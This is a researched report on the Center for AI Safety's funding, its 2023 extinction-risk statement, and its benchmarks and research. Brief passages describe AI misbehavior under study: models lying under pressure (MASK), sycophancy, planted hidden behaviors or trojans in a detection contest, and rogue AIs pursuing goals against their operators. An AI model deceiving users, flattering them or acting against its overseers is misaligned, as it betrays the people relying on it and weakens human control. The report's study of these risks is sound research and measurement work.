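US bankruptcy law allows the managers of a failed company to recover some of the gifts it made in the two years before it filed. It can be enough to show that the company was already insolvent and received nothing of comparable value in exchange, whether or not the recipient knew of any wrongdoing. A charity that took FTX's money in good faith could therefore have to give it back, even after spending it.

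John J. Ray III, who replaced Bankman-Fried as FTX's chief executive, set out to recover money that his predecessor had given to politicians, nonprofits and celebrity endorsers. His team spoke to CAIS by phone on August 22, 2023, and they exchanged emails between October 2 and 6. On October 10, FTX formally requested further talks and, by its account, got no reply.

On October 25, FTX asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena to get information about the payments and any related contracts. FTX's lawyers wrote that CAIS had refused to "voluntarily provide an accounting" of the money, according to PYMNTS, which asked CAIS for comment but had received none when it published. Even if FTX's account is accurate, the refusal is poor evidence that CAIS had something to hide, because a charity that expects a lawsuit has an obvious reason to withhold its records until a court orders it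 to produce them.

The motion itself was a request for information, not repayment. The contracts could have settled the question about donor restrictions, since a grant agreement normally sets out what the recipient may do with the money.

The IRS received CAIS's 2022 return on November 15, 2023, three weeks after the motion, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*. The balance sheet lists $100,114 of ordinary bills and accrued expenses, but no debt to FTX. This doesn't mean CAIS expected to keep the money, because under standard accounting rules an organization records a legal claim as a liability only when it will probably lose and can estimate the cost.

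Other recipients of FTX money did return funds to its estate. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several central effective altruism organizations, received about $22.5 million from FTX in a single year. Commenters under *habryka's quick takes* on the EA Forum worked out that its US arm agreed to return roughly that much.

The outcome of CAIS's own dispute with the estate does not appear to be public. The estate may have obtained the records and dropped the matter, or the two sides may have settled. Repaying $6.5 million would have cost the center nearly as much as it spent in all of 2024.

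### Open Philanthropy's four grants

Between November 2022 and October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to CAIS, worth $12,485,288 in total. All but the February 2023 grant were for general support, which made up 89 percent of the money and which a recipient can spend as it thinks best. General support gives a funder less say over individual projects than a project grant does, although an organization that hopes for a renewal still has reason to keep the funder happy.

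Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* describes CAIS as doing technical research and field-building to reduce catastrophic and existential risks. Open Philanthropy had added advocacy to the description by April 2023, a month before CAIS published its statement on extinction risk, so the funder knew by then that it was supporting more than research.

The one grant not for general support was $1,433,000 for a fellowship that brought in philosophers to work on AI safety. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* dates it to February 2023. According to Open Philanthropy, the grant also paid for a workshop on robustness to deliberate attacks and for competition prizes at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. That meeting had ended in December, so part of the grant covered past activities.

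CAIS's NeurIPS activities show that the source of a grant can be a poor guide to the kind of work it pays for. According to its tax return, CAIS's workshop at the 2022 conference drew more than 140 papers. In a separate contest, 70 teams submitted over 1,200 attempts at detecting trojans, or planted hidden behaviors. Both events were for machine learning researchers at their own conference, and effective altruist donors were paying for much of CAIS's work at the time.

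The fourth grant, of $1,866,559, was the last. Open Philanthropy called it an "exit grant" that would give CAIS about a year of operational support. Funders make exit grants to give an organization time to find other donors before it must cut staff or close programs.

The exit grant was small for a year's support. In 2023 CAIS spent $2.8 million on its computing cluster for outside researchers and $1.2 million on courses, workshops and other community building, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. The grant would have covered less than half of that. Open Philanthropy may have meant to support only the core staff, or it may have expected CAIS to also draw on its reserves and raise money elsewhere.

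Neither Open Philanthropy's notice nor Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* gives a reason for ending the support. Since the April grant, CAIS had become famous for its statement, Hendrycks had become an adviser to Musk's company xAI, and FTX was pressing the center for its records. Any or none of these could have played a part. A funder can also withdraw because it thinks a group is now well known enough to attract other donors.

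Open Philanthropy seems unlikely to have concluded that CAIS was doing harm, because it gave almost $1.9 million to keep CAIS going when it had no obligation to renew its support. A milder disagreement is quite possible.

### Donors since the exit grant

Impala lists CAIS's 2024 revenue as $10.2 million and its operating budget as $7.2 million, so CAIS did not shrink for lack of money. Impala also says that no single funder supplied half or more of the 2024 revenue. In 2022, one donor supplied nearly all of the center's revenue.

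According to Impala, the largest grant in 2024 was about $1.9 million. This may have been the exit grant, which rounds to the same number and does not appear among the payments Good Ventures reported for 2023. Impala also lists Good Ventures as a donor in 2025, along with the DW Gore Family Foundation and Founders Pledge. That listing is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy reversed its decision to stop funding the center, because Good Ventures could have paid a late installment, or Impala could date gifts by when the tax returns came out.

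Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, is the best documented of the later donors. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has an unusual way of choosing recipients. Several advisers, called recommenders, each estimate how much good an additional dollar would do at each applicant, depending on how much that applicant has already received. A computer program uses these estimates to distribute the money, with the recommenders taking turns. The recommenders then discuss the results and revise their estimates. Each funder, including Tallinn, decides how far to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

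In the second half of 2023, this process recommended $893,000 for CAIS, the largest sum it recommended from Tallinn's money in that round. A parallel program, Lightspeed Grants, added $16,154. The procedure favors applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, so a large grant doesn't mean the whole group admired CAIS. Recommenders could publicly disown a grant they disliked, but Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) records nobody doing so.

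Tallinn's money probably reached CAIS through Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Cause IQ lists a $909,000 grant from Founders Pledge, which matches the sum of his two gifts to the nearest thousand. If this is the same money, counting both the grant and the gifts would overstate CAIS's funding by $909,000 and its number of donors by one.

His later gifts to the charity were smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $289,000 for 2025 and $135,000 for 2026, with a further $357,000 for 2026 marked as a separate amount. Even with that amount included, his gifts to CAIS in these three rounds total $1.69 million, less than a seventh of what Open Philanthropy gave. He also gave $772,000 to the separate Action Fund in 2025.

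Some of Tallinn's advisers come from the same circles as effective altruists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, among that year's twelve recommenders, along with the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. It also lists Irene Solaiman, an AI policy researcher, in a track on fairness. Tallinn's support therefore ties the center to the network that funds work on existential risk, though more loosely than a grant from Open Philanthropy does.

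In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Good Ventures, also gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He and Tallinn both supported many of the AI safety groups on its list, including Apollo Research, Epoch AI and FAR AI, but CAIS received money only from Tallinn. This was not necessarily a snub, because Moskovitz is also not listed as a funder of METR, which evaluates AI models, or the Centre for the Governance of AI, and effective altruists accept both groups.

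Some effective altruists still recommended CAIS after the exit grant. In December 2024, the EA Forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in* suggested both CAIS and its Action Fund to donors. It credited them with "some of the bigger successes in AI policy", but warned that its list of suggestions was not very reliable.

Much of the other identifiable money came through donor-advised funds. The donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once, and later advises the sponsor where to send it. The sponsor's tax return lists CAIS as the recipient but does not identify the donor. Vanguard Charitable, Daffy and the National Philanthropic Trust are all such sponsors, and Impala lists the trust among the center's major funders. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation also manages many donor-advised funds. Its $2.5 million could have come from one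 committed effective altruist or from several donors with no connection to the movement.

Two of the gifts in 2024 came from institutions with a direct interest in AI research. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333, which is awkward for a group that warns about the dangers of OpenAI's products but was only about 3 percent of the year's revenue. Georgetown University passed on $360,869 as a subaward, a share of a grant it had received from another funder, which Grantable does not identify. Universities often share research grants in this way.

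Hendrycks also received support from outside the effective altruist funders. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, made him an AI2050 Early Career Fellow in 2023 for a project on representation engineering. He wanted to find the patterns inside a model that correspond to something like harmfulness, and then build "circuit breakers" that stop the model when those patterns appear. Most safety training instead rewards or penalizes what a model says. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* doesn't list the fellowship's amount. Like his student fellowships, it went to him as a researcher and not to the center's general budget, so it should be counted separately from the grants to CAIS.

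Most of CAIS's 2024 income has no identified source. The 2024 gifts that Grantable found total $2.3 million, or 23 percent of the $10.2 million that CAIS took in. If the $1.9 million grant was the exit grant, the identified share rises to about 41 percent, leaving some $6 million unexplained. Part of that may be investment income or other earnings. Much of the rest could be gifts from individuals, who do not publish tax returns.

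### Effective altruist money, or the only money available

FTX and Open Philanthropy gave CAIS at least $18,985,288. All other donors in the ledger together gave between $4.1 million and $5.5 million from 2023 through 2026, depending on how much of the community foundation's money came from Open Philanthropy. The two effective altruist donors therefore gave about four fifths of the money that outsiders can trace. Their share of everything CAIS has raised must be lower, because so much of the 2024 money is untraceable.

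One can read the early grants as making CAIS an effective altruist project. Bankman-Fried said he made money to give it away on effective altruist principles, and his company started paying CAIS within weeks of its creation. Hendrycks could have done the same research in a university department, but probably not with $6.5 million to spend in his first year after his doctorate. When the company's money stopped, Open Philanthropy replaced it. On this reading, effective altruists decided that an organization like CAIS should exist and funded it until it no longer needed their money.

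The rival reading is that CAIS turned to effective altruist donors because they would fund it. Few other donors in 2022 would have given millions of dollars to a new charity working on extinction risk from AI. Government science agencies mostly fund universities, and a new charity had no track record to show a cautious foundation. Effective altruist donors were meanwhile having trouble finding enough groups to fund, as MacAskill complained that year, so they had just as much reason to seek out someone like Hendrycks.

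Later events partly support this second reading. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes a fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. A researcher starting out then had more choice of donors than Hendrycks did in early 2022. But Tallinn also backed the fund, so some of the new money came from an earlier donor.

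FTX's Future Fund also gave $1.5 million to Cornell and $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, according to *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*. The grant does not make Cornell an effective altruist organization, but Cornell also did not depend on it. CAIS would have had almost no income in its first year without FTX's money.

The second reading better explains why CAIS took the money, but the funding still tied it to the effective altruist network, whatever its reasons for accepting it. In 2022 and 2023 CAIS depended on effective altruist donors about as heavily as an organization can. By 2024 it could raise more than it spent without a new grant from Open Philanthropy, and its dependence on any one donor had fallen sharply. Most of that year's donors remain anonymous, so it is impossible to tell whether CAIS had also become independent of effective altruists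 as a group.

Open Philanthropy gave CAIS $12.5 million and gave Russell's center at Berkeley more, over $17 million in three grants. The university employed Russell before the first grant and would have kept employing him without the money. Hendrycks had no such employer in November 2022, when his only large donor went bankrupt and could still ask for its money back.

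## The Statement on AI Risk, 2023

CAIS still depended on Open Philanthropy's money when it published the Statement on AI Risk on May 30, 2023. The statement reads, in full, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by the day it came out, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

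The sentence gives no probability or date for extinction and doesn't explain how AI would cause it. It also doesn't imply that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, since governments can prioritize several risks of different sizes. CAIS was less careful in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

### A sentence without a policy

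The idea came from David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge, who had been a visiting speaker in CAIS's 2022 summer program. In a Twitter thread at the launch, Hendrycks credited Krueger with proposing a one-sentence statement and helping to develop it, according to *OpenAI's Altman and other AI giants back warning about extinction risk*, TRPlane's translated copy of a TechCrunch report. Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, has told Canadian members of parliament that he "initiated" the statement. CAIS said in its newsletter that it wrote the statement. Both accounts can be true, but it is unclear who chose the exact words.

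Krueger told the parliamentarians that for most of his career extinction had been a taboo subject in the field, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. Similarly, according to the preamble on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page, people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement should create "common knowledge" of how many experts share the concern. A researcher who worries in private may stay silent because he thinks he is nearly alone, and a public list of names removes that reason even if it changes nobody's mind about the risk.

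The plan needed many signatories, and each additional claim would have put some of them off. Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and what to do about them. He said that a long list of proposed measures "dilutes the message".

CAIS also had the recent example of a letter that did propose a measure. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Elon Musk signed, but few people at the leading labs did. Some experts thought the letter overstated the risk, and others accepted the risk but not the remedy, according to a Verge report reproduced by techyes. No lab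 had adopted the pause by the time the CAIS statement appeared, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could all sign the statement and continue training models, because signing meant only agreeing on a priority. The head of an AI company could hardly have signed the pause letter without either halting work or explaining why he hadn't.

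The statement was in one respect harder to sign than the pause letter, because it required a belief about extinction, while people could support a pause for many other reasons. Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, signed the pause letter because he worried about lost jobs and about companies taking people's data without consent. He declined to sign the statement, according to Brownell's *Doom, Inc* (2023). He thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity had little basis in science and found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19.

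### How CAIS gathered and checked the signatures

Roose reports that the organizers first showed the statement to a few well-known researchers. One was Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and had left Google that month to talk freely about the dangers of AI. The statement then spread to the major labs, where employees signed it.

The Future of Life Institute helped by writing to people who had signed its own letter. Its president, Max Tegmark, emailed Brena with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". The institute's executive director told Brownell that the institute had contacted people in its network because it shared the statement's aim. The institute also gave CAIS a small grant that summer.

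Brownell presents the two letters as parts of a coordinated, well-funded campaign and points out that Open Philanthropy had funded both organizations. The institute replied that it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and had no affiliation with effective altruism. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and signed both letters, said that he belonged to neither organization and did not consider himself an effective altruist. The coordination over signatures is well documented, but the shared donor is weaker evidence that the organizations had a common plan.

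CAIS confirmed each signature by email or through personal contact. The process was slow at first. One commenter on the LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, complained that no new names had appeared since before the launch, which he said frustrated people who had signed and made the organization look untrustworthy. Someone helping the organizers replied that a team was working through the backlog and had already published more names. Confirmation by email shows that a signer is probably real, but it doesn't show that he understood the statement as CAIS did.

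### Who signed

By October 2024 the published list had about 690 names, nearly twice as many as at launch. CAIS put the most prominent people near the top, so the first 100 names alone would be a misleading sample. The table groups the first 100 and the last 100 by the affiliation each person gave, counting professors who also work for a company as academics.

| Affiliation | First 100 names | Last 100 names |
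|---|---|---|
| Universities, colleges and research institutes | 52 | 76 |
| Companies, founders and investors | 34 | 18 |
| Nonprofits for AI safety or existential risk | 0 | 3 |
| Government, other nonprofits and everyone else | 14 | 3 |

Most of the signatories in both samples were academics. People from the companies made up a much larger share of the names at the top of the list, which helps to explain why newspapers wrote about industry leaders. Across the whole list, almost 30 people gave OpenAI as their employer.

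Few signatories gave an affiliation with an effective altruist group. Five worked at Open Philanthropy and four at Longview Philanthropy and Raising for Effective Giving, which also direct donations by effective altruist principles. About 20 more worked at nonprofits devoted to AI safety or existential risk, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Together, these signatories make up about 4 percent of the list.

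That figure is too low, because some signatories' job titles don't show their ties to effective altruism. MacAskill appears as an Oxford professor, Dustin Moskovitz as the chief executive of the software company Asana and Jaan Tallinn as a co-founder of Skype. But even if the true share were three times as high, nearly nine in ten signatories would have come from outside the movement.

Some of the other signatories were Hendrycks's own contacts. Both of his doctoral advisers signed, as did several of his co-authors, including John Schulman and Collin Burns. Krueger, Sam Bowman, Holden Karnofsky and Joseph Carlsmith, who all spoke in the 2022 summer program, also signed. These contacts were a mix of machine learning researchers and effective altruists, and Hendrycks's career up to then had involved both groups. His contacts don't account for the many less prominent signatories, who include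 a professor of art in Ohio and a hematologist in Cape Town.

The end of the list also has a weakness as evidence of academic support, because CAIS labeled only about a third of the academics among the last 100 names as AI scientists, compared with about two thirds of those among the first 100. A hematologist's signature shows that the worry had spread, but it provides little information about AI. The list cannot show what share of AI researchers agreed with the statement, since CAIS did not publish how many people it had asked to sign.

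Some prominent researchers did not sign the statement. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed when it launched. Nor had any of Meta's leaders, though two Meta employees appear on the later list. Andrew Ng, who has taught machine learning to a very large online audience, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had refused to sign the pause letter and told Brownell he supposed nobody had asked him about the statement because his position was clear.

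Effective altruists funded CAIS, the charity that organized the statement, but most of the signatories worked at universities and had no visible tie to the movement. According to the CAIS newsletter, they came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia and India. CAIS could evidently attract support from well beyond its donors' circle. The statement was still advocacy rather than scholarship, even though professors signed it.

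### Press coverage and official responses

The statement got more attention than anything CAIS had done before. CAIS's review of the year, *AISN #28* (2023), lists coverage by the BBC, Reuters, the Guardian and many others, as well as the front page of the New York Times. It also says that the statement "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK".

The evidence for that second claim is thinner. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". When a reporter asked about it at the White House, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, replied that AI was very powerful and that its risks had to be mitigated first. A few months earlier she had laughed at a question about extinction. The best example is that the president of the European Commission quoted the whole sentence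 in her State of the Union address that year.

Governments had started to take an interest before the statement. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), a critique published on the day of the launch, mentions that Downing Street and a White House strategy document had both raised the risk of extinction. Sunak had met Altman and Hassabis the week before. The statement probably made it easier for officials to continue in the same direction, and it gave them a list of experts to cite.

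The statement did more to change what people could say without embarrassment. CAIS claims to have brought extinction risk inside the "Overton window", the range of opinions considered respectable in public. Sutton used the same term when he complained to Brownell of a deliberate effort to move the window, so a leading opponent and the organizers agree on the statement's purpose. Canada's innovation minister said that at the AI safety summit Britain hosted in November 2023, "everyone acknowledged" the potential existential risk. It is hard to judge how much of that change was due to the statement, because ChatGPT was released only six months before it and Hinton left Google only weeks before it.

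Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that the statement was a "watershed moment", but that the world was still not taking the steps needed to reduce the risk. AI companies had meanwhile become much more powerful and harder to regulate. On his account, the statement established that extinction should be discussed but had little effect on what companies built.

Later campaigners again asked for action. In 2025 more than 2,000 people, including Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. It was brief, like the CAIS statement, but demanded more than the pause letter had. By September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed such a ban. Axios' *AI's extinction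 debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people outside the labs increasingly hear talk of extinction as a safety alarm, like a warning about an aircraft.

### Did it draw attention from present harms?

Lazar and colleagues argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They doubted that extinction from AI was as urgent as the pandemic, which was still going on in May 2023, or nuclear war, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made an imminent threat. If existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they argued, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centers at once. If the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, the harms that AI was already doing should come first. They suspected that most signatories believed the danger was distant.

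Hendrycks had answered part of this in his launch thread, where he listed bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weaponization as important risks too and argued that societies can manage several risks at once. A week later the CAIS newsletter backed two proposals from the AI Now Institute, which works mainly on present harms. One would make developers legally liable for damage their systems do, and the other would let people override automated decisions. Some signatories shared both concerns. Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics lab at the University of Massachusetts, spoke of harm to minority groups as well as long-term catastrophe in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2023).

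The dilemma also overlooks that a distant danger can need urgent work if the defenses take a long time to build. Hendrycks made this point in the press release when he said that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19. Lazar and colleagues partly accept it, since they want precautions and institutions that would help with both present and future risks. Krueger accepts the other half of the dilemma. He thinks superintelligence may be about five years away, and he wants governments to stop companies from building it.

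Lazar and colleagues also object to the word "from". They take "risk of extinction from AI" to mean a machine acting on its own, and expect that a "rogue human" with AI's help would do serious damage much sooner. The statement's wording does not exclude such people, and the press release names malicious use as an immediate risk. The critics' objection about priorities is stronger. Societies can work on several risks at once, but ministers have limited time, and calling something a global priority is a request for some of it. Neither side showed whether attention or money had moved away from present harms.

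### Did it serve the companies?

Many critics distrusted the statement because of the executives who signed it. Lazar and colleagues noted that the greatest dangers of past technologies came from people who used them to gather wealth and power, and that the heads of AI companies were in the best position to do this. The rules these executives proposed would also strengthen their hold on the industry. Altman, for example, had told the Senate that AI needed regulation and had supported requiring the makers of the largest models to get government licenses, which small competitors might find hard to obtain.

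According to the TechCrunch report that TRPlane copied, another motive may have been to distract regulators from competition, copyright and the use of personal data by talking about a future catastrophe. TechCrunch also read the statement as an unofficial reply to Musk, since the pause letter he had signed would have held back OpenAI, the leader at the time. Several OpenAI employees signed the statement, and Musk apparently did not.

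Hendrycks described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried in private. This is plausible for some of them, but a sincere executive can still benefit, and the companies may well have used the statement for their own ends, though they did not create it. The commercial explanation fits the other signatories less well. Most were academics with no AI product to sell, and the man who proposed the statement wants to stop the companies' main project. Meta's leaders did not sign, although Meta would have had much the same interest in free publicity and in rules that favor large firms.

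### Did it commit anyone to anything?

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement and two days later wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not believe AI could cause human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI deserved about as much effort as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he considered "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". His name was still on the list of signatories in October 2024.

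Nobody knows how many others signed in the same spirit. One LessWrong commenter doubted that the signatories agreed on which danger was supposed to be existential, and suggested asking each of them to put probabilities on a list of risks. Such a survey would have been more informative than the statement and closer to academic research, but it would also have exposed the disagreements that the statement was meant to set aside. Sutton, in a related complaint about the wider campaign, said he had looked for an argument and could not find one. CAIS made its case elsewhere, notably in the paper "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks".

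The usual defense is that a longer text would have had fewer signatories. Another LessWrong commenter reasoned that the more a statement says, the more likely it is that someone whose name you want will disagree. If Krueger is right that the subject had been taboo, academics who signed did give up the option of keeping quiet.

The company heads who signed faced criticism later. Amodei's signature did not prevent a public statement against Anthropic in 2026. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* points out that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis chose to class their own product with smallpox and thermonuclear war, and calls it odd that AI founders now seem baffled when the public believes them.

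## The center's research, teaching and computing support, 2022 to 2026

The statement on extinction risk was advocacy, so the center's claim to be academic depends on its research and its support for other researchers. The center's *CAIS AI Safety Research* lists 33 papers dated 2022 or later, 25 technical and eight conceptual. Hendrycks is an author of 28 of the 32 papers whose authors it names. This is similar to a professor's laboratory, where the head is usually an author of most of the papers. The full list goes back to 2016, six years before the center existed, so it is partly Hendrycks's personal record.

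### The rule against safety through capability

The center does not do research that makes a model safer only by making it more capable. This rule follows an argument that Hendrycks and Mazeika made in 2022. Applying it requires a way to tell progress on safety from progress in general.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for a statistical way to do this. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety, and they wanted to know which safety benchmarks make that easy.

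They began by reducing each model's general ability to one number. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of mathematics and medical knowledge, and put them in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. The weights form a vector of length 1, called PC₁, and the score of model i is

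capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

If there were only two benchmarks and they rose and fell together, each would have a weight of about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41, and one that was a standard deviation above average on the first and a standard deviation below on the second would score 0. With the 12 benchmarks actually used, the score accounted for 71 percent of the variance among the chat models.

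Ren and colleagues then used Spearman's correlation to compare models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100 percent if the two rankings are identical and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. They reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, which is a guide to what counts as high. They treated anything below 40 percent as low.

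| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
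| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined tracked capability closely. A company could raise its scores on the top four rows of the table just by training a bigger model. Sycophancy got worse as models improved, so scale alone was not solving it.

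Some of Hendrycks's own earlier work scored poorly, which makes the results more believable. ETHICS, which he helped create as a doctoral student, was closely tied to capability, and ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs he also helped make, had a correlation of 97.9 percent with ordinary accuracy in image recognition. But MACHIAVELLI and WMDP, which also come from his group, did well. The WMDP result follows almost automatically from the scoring, which rewards a model for not knowing things. WMDP is as closely tied to capability as ETHICS, but its scores fall as capability rises. Ren and colleagues accept it because no developer can improve the score by scaling up.

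The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A forecaster who always says 60 percent and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who always says 90 percent and is right 90 percent of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure, gives the second, more accurate forecaster a better score because it adds a term equal to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. The term is 0.24 for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the second, and lower is better. Among language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error, which lacks the extra term, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

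A benchmark that tracks capability across models may still be useful for comparing two training methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues concede that this would work if people used the benchmark only for such comparisons, but they doubt that people will. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported a bias test as a safety measure although the test's makers had meant it only as a control. The correlations come from models available in 2024 and may have changed since.

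By mid-2024, the center was also publicly criticizing research that many effective altruists favor, though their movement had paid for most of the center's early work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues argue that "alignment theory", which reasons from large risks down to research problems, is a counterproductive guide and that measurement should replace it. They say scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check, had become popular with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but not much elsewhere. Both scalable oversight datasets they tested mostly measured capability.

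The center released MASK in March 2025, a benchmark that tries to measure honesty separately from accuracy by testing whether a model will lie under pressure. According to the center, larger models were more accurate on MASK but no more honest.

### "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks"

Three weeks after the extinction statement, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside published the argument that the statement had left out. Their paper, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", sorts the dangers into four categories by their cause:

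- Malicious use, where someone deliberately uses AI to do great harm.
- AI races, where competition between companies or countries pushes them to deploy systems before they are safe.
- Organizational risks, where a developer causes a disaster by accident, for example through a poor safety culture.
- Rogue AIs, where people lose control of a system that pursues goals of its own.

For each category, the paper describes particular hazards, gives a story of how things might go wrong, sketches an ideal outcome and suggests remedies. Only the last category requires an AI that acts against its operators, so a reader who finds that far-fetched can still accept the other three. The stories make the dangers easier to picture but are poor evidence of how likely those dangers are. The paper is closer to a textbook chapter than to the experimental work Hendrycks was known for. The center's later teaching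 uses much the same scheme.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The center's best-known benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, is similar to MMLU but harder. Hendrycks had introduced MMLU at Berkeley, and it no longer distinguished between the leading models. The center built the new exam with Scale AI, a data company that Hendrycks has advised.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Each question needed a single answer that a computer could check and that a quick web search would not turn up. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

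Contributors had to test every question on several leading models before submitting it. An exact-answer question passed only if all the models got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve these questions, and the organizers and selected reviewers chose the final set in a second round.

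The public exam now has 2,500 questions. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, an April 2025 review, gives the number as 3,000. The organizers removed faulty and easily searched questions after the release, which probably explains the difference. About 14 percent of the questions include an image, and 24 percent are multiple choice. The organizers keep other questions private to detect models that have memorized the public ones.

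The first models tested, now several generations old, scored very low. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7 percent and its reasoning model o1 got 8.0 percent. The best result, 13.4 percent, came from o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. The models were also badly overconfident, with calibration errors of between 73 and 89 percent. Phan and colleagues note that scores were low partly by design, because they had removed the questions that models could answer. They thought models might pass 50 percent by the end of 2025, and warned that even a high score would not show that a model could do research on its own.

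The main complaint has been about wrong answers in the answer key. Reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, a serious weakness in an exam that only specialists can mark. The filter then increased the share of faulty questions. If contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 with a wrong official answer, and the models solve 80 percent of the sound ones, only 190 sound questions survive. Nearly all the faulty ones also survive, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong, so their share rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent.

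Phan and colleagues responded by paying people to report errors and recruiting students to work through a sample of questions. They also had experts audit 200 questions, revised the exam, and then had another 200 audited. In the final audit, the experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4 percent of the official answers. Because the sample was small, the rate across the whole exam could easily be anywhere from 10 to 20 percent.

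After outside critics questioned the biology, chemistry and health answers, the organizers also reviewed a set of them and found disagreement on about 18 percent. If one dissenting expert was enough to reject a question, the figure rose to 25 percent, close to what the critics' method would give. Phan and colleagues argue that this standard is too strict, since in several cases one reviewer knew of an old paper that settled the answer and the others did not. They add that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments and can't be looked up.

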